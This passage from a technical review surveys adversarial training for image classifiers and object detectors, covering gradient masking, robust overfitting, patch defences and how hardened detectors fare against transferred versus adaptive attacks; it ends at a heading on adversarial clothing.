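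### Gradient masking

Most robustness tests use attacks that change each pixel according to the model's gradients. Single-step adversarial training can cause gradient masking, in which those gradients stop pointing towards higher loss. The attacks then fail even though pixel changes that would cause misclassification still exist.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why. In single-step training, a model can achieve a low loss either by resisting all permitted changes or by curving its loss sharply around each training image, so that a single step produces a harmless change. A low training loss therefore does not show which of these the model has learned.

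One test used a classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, that Kurakin and others had trained on single-step attacks for an earlier study. A single-step attack caused 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could cause on an undefended version of the network, but only 7% on the trained version. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, but they pointed in directions that didn't help the attack.

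Transferred attacks showed that the adversarially trained model was more vulnerable than direct attacks suggested. Single-step attacks computed on the model itself gave it an error rate of 26.6%, but attacks computed on a different, undefended network raised that to 36.3%, even though an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. On the undefended version of the model, direct attacks produced an error rate of 69.6%, compared with 43.8% for transferred attacks.

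Tramèr and colleagues proposed augmenting the training set with attacks computed on other, fixed models. The model being trained can't weaken these attacks, because they don't depend on its weights. A network the team trained this way won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which the attackers had no access to its weights. The team's theorem covers only future transfer attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those in training.

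Many defences also masked gradients by design, without adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking gradients, whether by using operations that have no gradient, adding randomness, or running computations so long that the gradients vanished or exploded.

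Athalye and colleagues found ways round all three. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function $g$ that has no useful gradient before passing it to the classifier $f$. Because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can run the cleaning step normally but treat it as if it did nothing when calculating gradients:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The resulting gradient is inexact but good enough to guide an attack over many steps. For randomised defences, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Of the seven defences with masked gradients, the six for colour photographs fell to 0–9% accuracy, while the one for handwritten digits retained 55%. The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training. PGD training on CIFAR-10 kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and a variant kept 15% at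 about half that limit.

The same study lists five warning signs of masking:

- single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones;
- attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it;
- an attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds successful changes that gradient attacks miss;
- raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Researchers who proposed later defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that the list of signs doesn't cover every case and isn't a conclusive test. Even an attack with several steps is not always enough. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the model.

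Researchers have responded mainly by standardising the tests. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with evaluations of more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack, which includes attacks with and without access to the model's internals. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, especially when there are signs in AutoAttack's output that it has overestimated a model's robustness. Because a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to each new defence, a good AutoAttack score is still weaker evidence than withstanding a determined adaptive attacker.

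### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail if it continues for too long. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving. But when Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, and then climbed to 51.4%. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout that rise. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

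| Dataset | Limit on each pixel | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual and affects only new images. The model continues to learn the attacked versions of its training images, but what it learns does not apply to other images. This is a practical example of the sample gap that the theory describes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that models memorise training examples that they cannot classify robustly in any general way.

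The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the version of the model that did best on them under attack. With a smaller network than in the table, this version had an error rate of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best version from the whole run. Other standard ways to reduce overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Blanking out random squares of each image gave 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalising large weights gave 53% or more. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

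Early stopping also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, had a reported error rate of 43.4%, apparently a large advance on PGD training, but that figure came from a model whose training was stopped early. When Rice and colleagues also stopped PGD training early, its error rate was 42.3% under the same attack and with the same network design. Larger networks were more robust, but they also lost robustness late in training.

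*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the min-max formula itself, in which the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. The work proposes an attack that instead maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting in its experiments.

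### Loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on clean images than normally trained ones do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In the paper's setting, some features help to classify clean images, but an attacker can easily make them indicate the wrong class, so a robust model has to ignore them.

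The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a numerical version of Tramèr and Boneh's setting, in which each image has one strong pixel and many weak ones. The strong pixel matches the label $y$ with probability 90%, and each of the $d$ weak pixels is $10y/\sqrt d$ plus the same Gaussian noise as in that setting. If $d$ is 10,000, each weak pixel has a mean of only $0.1y$, but their average almost always has the same sign as $y$. Using the weak pixels therefore gives nearly 100% clean accuracy, against 90% for the strong pixel alone.

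An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.2 can move the mean of the weak pixels from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must use the weak pixels to correctly classify at least nine in ten of the images whose strong pixel is misleading. After the attack, an image whose strong pixel is correct looks just like one of those misleading images from the other class, so the classifier usually gets it wrong. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

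The loss of clean accuracy on real photographs depends on the perturbation limit used in training. On ImageNet, single-step models that Wong and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 60.90% with a limit of 2/255 and 55.45% with a limit of 4/255. The trade-off also appeared in the collapse that Pan recorded, where accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% as accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Clean accuracy rose because the single-step attack had become so weak that the model was in effect training on clean images.

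Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on clean images less than it once did. Early PGD-trained models for CIFAR-10 scored about 87%, while a much larger model from 2024 scored 93.68%. The best undefended models score close to 100%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and clean accuracy trade off in their setting, but real photographs may contain enough robust features to make the trade-off small.

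### Weak transfer to other kinds of perturbation

The impossibility results show that resistance to one kind of perturbation can, in principle, rule out resistance to another. Experiments have tested how often this matters in practice. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of attack and tested them on others. Robustness often carried over only partly. Training on elastic deformations, which warp the image, gave little protection against some other attacks and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them.

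Kang and colleagues also found that whether a defence seems to transfer depends on the strength of the test attack. They therefore recommended testing each type of attack at a wide range of strengths.

Kaufmann and colleagues extended this work in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019. Their benchmark now includes 18 attacks that do not follow the usual limits on pixel changes. They found that a model's score under the usual attacks poorly predicted its score under these. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, tests 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but all 16 did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

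### Whether more data and computing power help

If the sample gap is the main problem, larger training sets should reduce it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this goes on CIFAR-10. The real dataset is small, so they used image generators to create up to 100 million new pictures, then trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights. They fitted the results to a formula of the form

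$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Bartoldson and colleagues let $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated pictures are, since poor pictures limit what extra data can achieve.

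The formula suggested that earlier networks had been too large for their data. Following it, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, ahead of a previous record-holder with 267 million. Their largest model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, compared with the previous best of 71.07% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Amini and colleagues later reported 75.28% in *MeanSparse* (2024), after modifying a trained model to ignore small variations in its internal features. For comparison, PGD training scored 47% in the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues.

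More scale helps, but the computation required rises rapidly. Under the fitted formula, accuracy levels off at about 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so they are better evidence that scaling alone is impractical than of the maximum achievable accuracy.

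Part of the limit on accuracy comes from the attacked test images. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 that their best model got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming that people would correctly label the images that the model got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Excluding these raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small and its participants weren't independent, but it shows that a change of 8/255 can affect what people see in a 32×32-pixel image.

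Scores for fast training methods have risen more slowly. In 2026, Pan reported an AutoAttack score of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, the highest Pan knew of for a fast method. That score came from a much smaller network and far less data than the 73.71% score, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the training method.

### The first patch training for classifiers

The studies above provide little evidence about patches. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) first tested two existing defences, PGD training with bounded global perturbations and a certified defence called randomised smoothing. Neither gave much protection against adversarial spectacle frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs or printed patches.

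They then trained classifiers on rectangles instead. For each image, the attack first finds the position where a plain grey rectangle would most harm the classifier's accuracy, then optimises the pixels inside it. The resulting classifiers were much more robust to the frames, stickers and patches. This is some of the earliest evidence that patch training can generalise beyond its own attack, since spectacle frames are not solid rectangles. However, all three test attacks were visible patterns that covered a limited part of the image, so none resembled a texture over a whole object.

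In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) also optimised the patch's position during training. Their classifiers for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs became considerably more robust to patches with optimised positions, without losing accuracy on clean images. But the test attacks were of the same kind as the training attacks, so the result is mainly evidence of robustness to new patches of that kind.

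Both of these methods make a separate patch for each image, but a printed patch has to work in many scenes. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) trained models against universal patches, which are designed to work across many images. The best universal patch changes whenever the model's weights change, and recomputing it each time would be very slow, so they kept a large collection of patches and updated it gradually as the model trained. This increased robustness to universal patches in both image classification and traffic-light detection.

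### Which failures should carry over to object detectors

Gradient masking should carry over almost unchanged from classifiers to detectors, because it depends on how the attacker searches and not on the form of the model's output. Detectors may be more prone to it, because the hard cut-offs they use to discard boxes provide no useful gradient. A patch detector that masks part of the image adds another operation with the same problem. If an attack on a hardened detector fails, the researcher needs to try more attack iterations, transferred patches and attacks that don't use gradients before attributing the failure to the training.

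Robustness should also transfer weakly between attacks in object detectors, since there is no general reason for a model trained on some attacks to resist others. Experiments on global perturbations can't show how weak the transfer is from patches to textures.

Robust overfitting is likely in detectors, but less certain because Rice and colleagues tested neither detectors nor patches. It is likely because COCO is far smaller than the set of 500 million samples that Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their best model on a much simpler task. Developers who reuse a few ready-made patches could also train a detector that memorises those patches, and more photographs would not fix that.

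Catastrophic overfitting is only assumed to affect patch-trained detectors. The experiments used attacks that change every pixel slightly in a single step, whereas developers often optimise training patches over many steps and allow much larger changes. Ready-made patches should offer some protection against it, since the detector can't weaken them during training. If a detector collapses when its developers enlarge the training patches, the cause could be something else, even if the collapse looks like catastrophic overfitting.

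The evidence on whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images is mixed. The proof of a loss by Tsipras and colleagues assumes an attacker who can reverse all the weakly predictive features at once, which a patch on one part of a person cannot do. Rao and colleagues found no loss for classifiers. Detectors can also get worse on ordinary images by raising false alarms, as Bayer and colleagues saw, which classifiers cannot do.

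## Hardened object detectors tested against new patches, before and after the attacker adapts

A hardened object detector can work almost normally against patches optimised on its undefended version and still fail against patches optimised on the hardened version. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse measured both cases in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2021), using the same detectors and attack methods. They described their defence as the first to harden object detectors against patches during training.

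### Training a detector against a patch generator

Gittings and colleagues produced training patches with a neural network instead of optimising them one at a time. This network, the generator, turns random numbers and the name of a class into a finished patch. The set-up comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Here the object detector replaced the second network. The generator was trained to fool the detector, and the detector to give correct output on both clean and patched images. The generator first trained alone for 270,000 rounds, then the two trained together, in alternation, for another 270,000.

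These patches make the detector report an object where the patch lies, instead of hiding an object. The generator learnt to attack all 80 COCO classes. The training software pasted each patch at a random place in the image, rotated it by up to 20 degrees and scaled it to 5% to 25% of the image.

Gittings and colleagues attacked ten of the classes with two methods that did not involve the generator, so the hardened detector had not been trained against either. One optimises the patch's pixels directly. The other uses a deep image prior, a network that draws the patch and steers it towards more natural textures. They ran each method once on the undefended detector, whose weights are public, and once on the hardened detector.

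Like Thys and colleagues, they also tested a square of random noise, which shows roughly how much accuracy even a perfect defence would lose.

### How much of the damage the training undid

The clearest example is Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the smaller of the two feature-extraction networks used. Before hardening, its mean AP (AP averaged over the ten test classes, out of 100) was 41.79 on clean images, 35.11 with the noise square and 3.86 with a directly optimised patch. After hardening, the first two scores were similar, at 41.38 and 36.39. The score rose from 3.86 to 33.06 against the patches made on the undefended detector, but only to 5.63 against patches optimised on the hardened one.

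One way to summarise such results is the share of the gap that training recovered:

$$R=\frac{\text{AP}_{\text{hardened, patch}}-\text{AP}_{\text{undefended, patch}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{hardened, noise}}-\text{AP}_{\text{undefended, patch}}}$$

A defence that did nothing would score 0%, and one that made the patch no worse than noise would score 100%. For the transfer attack, $R$ is (33.06 − 3.86) / (36.39 − 3.86), or 90%. For the adaptive attack, it is (5.63 − 3.86) / (36.39 − 3.86), or 5%. Gittings and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it follows from their scores, as do the figures for the other detectors:

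| Detector | Direct optimisation, transfer | Direct optimisation, adaptive | Image prior, transfer | Image prior, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 90% | 5% | 16% | 1% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 94% | 8% | 41% | 26% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 90% | 3% | 37% | 3% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 73% | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 100% | 29% | 39% | 30% |

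Even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, protection depended heavily on how the patches were made. Against patches made with the image prior, the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN scored 4.75 before hardening and 9.71 after. Gittings and colleagues suggest that their generator could not produce patches similar enough to these. A developer who tested only direct optimisation would have concluded that the detector generalised well to new attack methods.

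When the attacker adapted, the image prior reduced that detector's score to 5.11, so almost none of the defence remained. The researchers think the generator did not produce enough different attacks, perhaps because of too little training or a poor choice of optimiser or schedule. Resolution may also have contributed, because the generator drew patches of 64 by 64 pixels while the test patches were 300 by 300, which gave the attacker about 22 times as many pixels to adjust. Under any of these explanations, the search during training missed attacks that the developer meant to cover.

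The largest model, Mask R-CNN with ResNeXt-101, did better, scoring 14.89 and 17.55 under the two adaptive attacks, compared with 4.36 and 7.72 before hardening. Hardening gave it real protection, though 14.89 is still only a third of its clean score. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Faster R-CNN with the same feature extractor recovered just 8% against direct optimisation. The paper gives one score for each combination and no measure of spread, so small differences between detectors mean little. The drop from 90% to 5% is far too large to dismiss as noise, and directly optimised patches produced a large drop on all five detectors.

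### Repeating the exchange for several rounds

If a new patch defeats the hardened detector, the developer can add it to the training data and retrain. Bayer and colleagues tested how well repeating this process works in a January 2026 preprint, since published in the proceedings of ICPR 2026, a pattern-recognition conference. They began with patches that hide people from an ordinary YOLOv10 detector and continued until they had detectors from five rounds of training.

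They varied two things: how many patches to make in each round, and whether to keep the old ones.

| New patches per round | Patches used in training | Patches in round five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Latest only | 1 | Weak against patches from every round |
| Three | Latest only | 3 | Better, but each round lost some resistance to the previous round's patches |
| One | All so far | 5 | Later detectors benefited from the earlier patches |
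| Three | All so far | 15 | The best scores overall, even in early rounds |

Bayer and colleagues tested the detectors on four held-back patches per round, giving each person in COCO's validation images a 50% chance of carrying one. They also tested each detector with plain grey squares in place of the patches, for the same purpose as the noise square. The undefended detector had an AP of 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey squares, on a scale from 0 to 1.

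With one patch per round and no old patches, adversarial patches lowered AP to an average of 0.10 below the grey-square score, and to 0.16 below it in the worst case. These drops are hard to compare with the more severe collapse that Gittings and colleagues recorded, because about half the people in this test carried no patch, so even a perfect hiding attack would have left many correct detections.

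Training on three patches per round gave better results but also exposed a weakness in using only the latest patches. A detector resisted the patches from its own round fairly well, but its successor did worse against them in every round where the comparison was possible. Once the old patches were gone from the training data, training no longer rewarded the detector for resisting them. A developer who updated a detector against the newest attack could therefore make an older attack work again, allowing an attacker to reuse an old printed patch.

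*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) offers a theoretical reason to keep every past patch in training. It treats the attacker and a classifier as players in a repeated game and uses a strategy called fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who responds only to the last move can cycle forever from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. A player who responds to the whole history has less reason to drop a defence that still matters. For adversarial training, this means giving every past patch equal weight.

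Bayer and colleagues found that keeping the old patches prevented this kind of forgetting. It also raised the detectors' AP with grey squares from 0.52 to 0.54, while clean AP stayed within about 0.01 of its original value. Neither this study nor the one with the generator found anything like the loss of clean accuracy common in classifiers.

### Patches from hardened detectors used on other models

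Bayer and colleagues also tried their patches on 21 undefended detectors from four generations of the YOLO family. When training kept all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to these detectors, though the trend was uneven. When training used only the latest patches, the second round's patches did considerably more damage than the first's, but later ones became less effective. The researchers suggest that the undefended detectors may work internally more like early-round detectors than later ones.

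The transfer tests don't show whether the detectors trained on three patches per round scored better because they were more robust or because the patches were weaker. On the 21 other detectors, patches from rounds three, four and six of the three-patch design led to a lower AP than those of the one-patch design. Bayer and colleagues read this as support for weaker patches, but a lower AP means that the patches did more damage, which would favour the explanation that the detectors were more robust.

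A similar effect exists in image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 classifiers adversarially and reports that attacks made on such models consistently transfer better to other models than attacks made on normally trained ones. Publishing a hardened model may therefore help people attack other models.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on its own is not sufficient to harden a detector efficiently against patches of this kind. Later detectors did better on average than earlier ones, but when fresh patches arrived they recovered only part of the way to their grey-square scores. The evidence supports that conclusion for the procedure they used. It is weaker evidence about what a better procedure might achieve, for several reasons that they mostly acknowledge themselves:

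- They attacked only the class "person".
- They optimised the patches on INRIA Person, a small collection of pictures of people, and trained and tested the detectors on COCO.
- Patch sizes did not match. Measured against the shorter side of a person's box, patches covered 30% to 60% during optimisation, 75% to 90% during detector training and 50% in the main tests.
- Other settings might have produced stronger patches.

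The size mismatch matters most. The detectors never trained on patches of the size used in the main tests, so a developer who matched the two might get better results. Computing time prevented a longer experiment. Each patch took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics card, so the 15 training patches in the largest design took more than two days, not counting the time to train detectors or make test patches. It remains unknown whether the exchange between attacker and defender would eventually settle or go on indefinitely.

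### Whether other experiments find the same gap

More recent work resembles these studies but isn't an exact replication, because it uses different detectors, attacks and measures. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, developed a way to make varied patches in 4.5 hours each instead of 49. They pasted 50 of these patches into 2,345 COCO images and trained a YOLOv5 detector on an equal mixture of clean and patched images. With these patches, the original detector missed 62.1% of objects. The hardened detector missed 16.2% with the same patches, but 58.8% after they ran the attack again on the hardened detector.

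Only 7% of the improvement therefore remained. That is close to the 5% for Faster R-CNN, and this test was easier in one respect, because the new patches came from the same procedure as the training patches. Lee and colleagues present the result as an improvement in the model's inherent robustness, but judging by their figures, the detector seems to have mostly learnt to cope with 50 particular patches.

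Li and colleagues also report that detectors trained with their method resist attacks transferred from other models better than they resist attacks optimised on the detectors themselves. *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for driving, found that detectors with ordinary adversarial training maintained their performance when the test attack matched the one used in training, but performed worse when the object class or the form of the patch changed.

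The main counterexample is an older traffic-light detector, a YOLOv3 model that Metzen and colleagues trained in 2021 with a gradually updated collection of ten patches. For each training image, the software picked one patch, improved it with three steps against the current model and moved the stored copy part of the way towards the result. The next search could then start from a patch that was already fairly strong.

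The adaptive attacks used 4,000 steps and a range of starting points, step sizes and objectives. The table gives each training method's mean AP, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the attack that lowered it most. All of these detectors scored 0.41 on clean images.

| Training | Worst mean AP under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 |
| Single patch, one step per image | 0.17 |
| Ten patches, one step per image | 0.27 |
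| Ten patches, three steps, random starting patterns | 0.35 |
| Ten patches, three steps, starting from pieces of real images | 0.38 |

Even though the attacker had full access to the model, the best version closed about 91% of the gap between the ordinary detector's score of 0.09 under attack and the clean score of 0.41. Adversarial training can therefore still work when the attacker adapts. Its success seems to depend on the number and variety of training patches and on how well they keep up with the model as it changes.

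The task was also easier in important ways. The patches covered only 0.45% of the image, and the researchers kept them off the traffic lights during training. The dataset has four classes, compared with COCO's 80, and the scoring accepted boxes with an IoU of just 0.1. A much larger patch, or one placed directly on the object, would give an attacker more opportunity to fool the detector. Without a test that changes one of these conditions at a time, it is hard to say how much of the success came from the training method.

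In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) pasted random patterns onto cars in the training images instead of optimised patches, and blacked out the background in later stages of training. They had only 780 training images, from an aerial camera, and when they tried adversarial training by fine-tuning, it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. They measured the detector's average confidence in each real car, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting it.

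The hardened detector's confidence was 0.92 on clean images, 0.73 under a transfer attack and 0.62 under the main adaptive attack. For an ordinary fine-tuned version, the figures were 0.96, 0.36 and 0.14. It is encouraging that the hardened detector's confidence fell less between the transfer and adaptive attacks than the ordinary version's did, but the test set had 63 images from one street and covered one class of object.

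This experiment also shows that AP can stay high when an attack succeeds. Under the adaptive attack, the fine-tuned detector had an AP of 0.95 but an average confidence of 0.14. AP depends on whether true boxes rank above false ones, and the cars still ranked highly after their scores fell. An operator using the normal threshold would have seen few or none of them.

### When the patch becomes a sign of the object

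A detector can also score well under attack by learning to treat a patch as a sign that a person is present. In the training images that Bayer and colleagues used, patches appeared only inside people's bounding boxes. A detector could therefore lower its training loss by raising its "person" score whenever it recognised a patch, without getting any better at finding the person behind it.

Bayer and colleagues put patches on only one person in four, so the detector still has to find the other three by normal means. But using fewer patches doesn't make a patch a less reliable sign of a person, because it still never appears without one. To stop the detector from learning that association, the developer has to put some patches on walls, roads and other backgrounds and leave the labels unchanged. Gittings and colleagues in effect did this by placing patches anywhere in the picture.

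Testing needs the same precaution, because if patches appear only on people, a detector that has learnt the shortcut scores higher and looks robust. Bayer and colleagues therefore also pasted patches at random positions in their test images, where such a detector would report people who weren't there.

The detector that Lee and colleagues hardened had an AP of 0.468 on clean images, 0.755 on images with training patches, and about 0.75 on images with random noise squares. The higher scores with patches or noise are a warning sign, because covering part of an object should not make it easier to find. The clean and patched tests may not have used the same images, the detector may have used the squares to locate objects, or some test images may have overlapped with the training data. Lee and colleagues do not explain the higher scores. When they attacked the hardened detector again, its AP dropped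 to 0.300.

Other patterns in the training data can cause similar problems. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds, it began to falsely detect objects in ordinary backgrounds, apparently because every visible region in the training images contained a car. AP on clean images fell to 0.64, then returned to 1.00 after they added a training stage that mixed in complete images.

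### Which attacker to prepare for

Transfer and adaptive tests can produce such different results that the choice between them largely decides whether a defence looks successful. Wang and colleagues use transfer attacks to judge whether a defence is useful in practice, because these are the most practical for an attacker. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) calls transfer a mainstream approach to attacking detectors, but adds that existing patches usually perform poorly on the high-resolution images used in driving.

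Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, go further and call an attacker with full access to the model unrealistic. They trained image classifiers against attacks transferred from public models. On ImageNet, their defence kept 62% accuracy under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and its accuracy on clean images was only two points below that of an undefended model. If attackers can't get full access, a developer who defends against it may give up a good deal of protection against transferred attacks.

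*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) attributes the view that "real attackers don't compute gradients" to Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who did. Transfer attackers usually compute gradients too, on a model of their own. If the observation holds for cameras, it therefore casts doubt on the realism of both tests and gives no reason to prefer either.

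One reason to run adaptive tests is that developers can't control what attackers will know later. Gittings and colleagues point out that someone may obtain a deployed network and its weights. Athalye and colleagues liken a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data. A patch made on the undefended detector predates the defence, so testing with it can't reveal how well the defence works once an attacker adapts to it.

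An attacker who knows that a company uses adversarial training could also do more than the transfer attacker in these experiments, by hardening a public detector with a published method and optimising patches on it. Bayer and colleagues tested something close to this when they tried patches from each round on detectors from other rounds. In the design with one patch per round and no old patches, later-round patches did much more damage on average than first-round patches. A high score against patches from an undefended model may therefore overstate protection even when the real weights stay secret.

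Adaptive tests still depend on the tester's skill. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

With patches too, measured robustness depends on how the adaptive attack is set up. Metzen and colleagues tested a detector trained with an earlier method that updates a single patch. It scored 0.40 under an adaptive attack that started from a random pattern, almost as high as on clean images, but 0.26 when the attack was restricted to smooth patterns. When Wang and colleagues started their adaptive search from the transfer patch, the detector's confidence stayed at 0.62. Starting from random pixels reduced it to 0.48, just below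 the threshold for reporting a car.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) considers an attacker between these two cases, who can submit images and see the detector's scores but not its weights. The attack tries promising positions, adjusts the pixels according to how the scores change, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. Neither Gittings and colleagues nor Bayer and colleagues tested this kind of attack. Its success against the hardened ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN would probably depend on the number of queries allowed. The earlier results of 33.06 for an attacker with no access and 5.63 for one with full access are rough guides to the range.

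## Hardened object detectors tested against kinds of attack left out of training

The strongest evidence that adversarial training can protect against a kind of attack left out of training comes from PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training), which Li and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025. They trained detectors on small patches combined with faint noise over the whole image, then tested them on people in adversarial clothing, which never appeared in the training images.

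### How PBCAT makes its training images

Earlier patch training for classifiers spent several passes through the network on finding a good position for each patch or improving its pixels. Li and colleagues estimate that this cost grows in proportion to the number of objects in the picture, so a street scene with 20 people would take 20 times as long. PBCAT needs one forward and one backward pass per update, however many objects there are. It processes each batch of images as follows:

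1. Each true box has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The patch starts as a square with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal, centred on a random point that is usually near the middle of the box.
2. The software divides the square into a grid of 64 sub-patches and averages the size of the loss gradient within each. Where the gradient is large, small changes to the pixels have a large effect on the detector's loss.
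3. It keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages and leaves the original image visible in the other 32.
4. It changes the pixels in the sub-patches it kept by up to 64/255 and adds a bounded global perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image.
5. It trains on the same batch eight times in a row, updating both the attack and the detector each time.

The total change to an image is

$$\delta=\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le\tfrac{64}{255},\quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\tfrac{4}{255}$$

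where $\delta_p$ is the patch, $M$ is the mask that selects the 32 sub-patches and $\delta_g$ is the global perturbation.

PBCAT saves most of its computation in the last step, which uses "free" adversarial training. In this existing shortcut, one backward pass supplies the gradients for updating both the attack and the detector's weights. Each repeat moves the patch's pixels by 8/255, so eight repeats are just enough to reach the limit of 64/255. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for global perturbations alone.

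Li and colleagues added the global perturbation because textures cover far more of a person than a patch does. A faint perturbation affects every pixel and leaves the object recognisable, whereas training on very large patches can hide the object the detector is supposed to learn.

### The robust starting point

PBCAT builds on AdvOD, a method for training detectors on bounded global perturbations. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) proposed AdvOD in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. A detector's backbone extracts features from the image, and developers usually pre-train it as a classifier on ImageNet. Earlier adversarial training for detectors started from an ordinary backbone and introduced attacks only when training on detection images, whereas AdvOD starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

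The robust backbone made a large difference on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. With the same training loss and a perturbation limit of 8/255, it raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 32.2 under an attack on the classification loss. Li, Chen and Hu point out that detection datasets are usually small, so it helps to learn robust features from a larger collection first.

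They also re-tested earlier hardened detectors, using attack steps a quarter the size of the perturbation limit. Previous evaluations had used steps as large as the whole limit. One defence, AARD, had a published AP50 of 41.5 but scored 0.7 under the smaller steps, slightly worse than an undefended detector.

PBCAT needs a robust backbone, which also limits where developers can use it. Li and colleagues did not test it on YOLO detectors because no adversarially pre-trained YOLO backbones were available and training one was beyond the scope of their work.

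### Results on adversarial clothing

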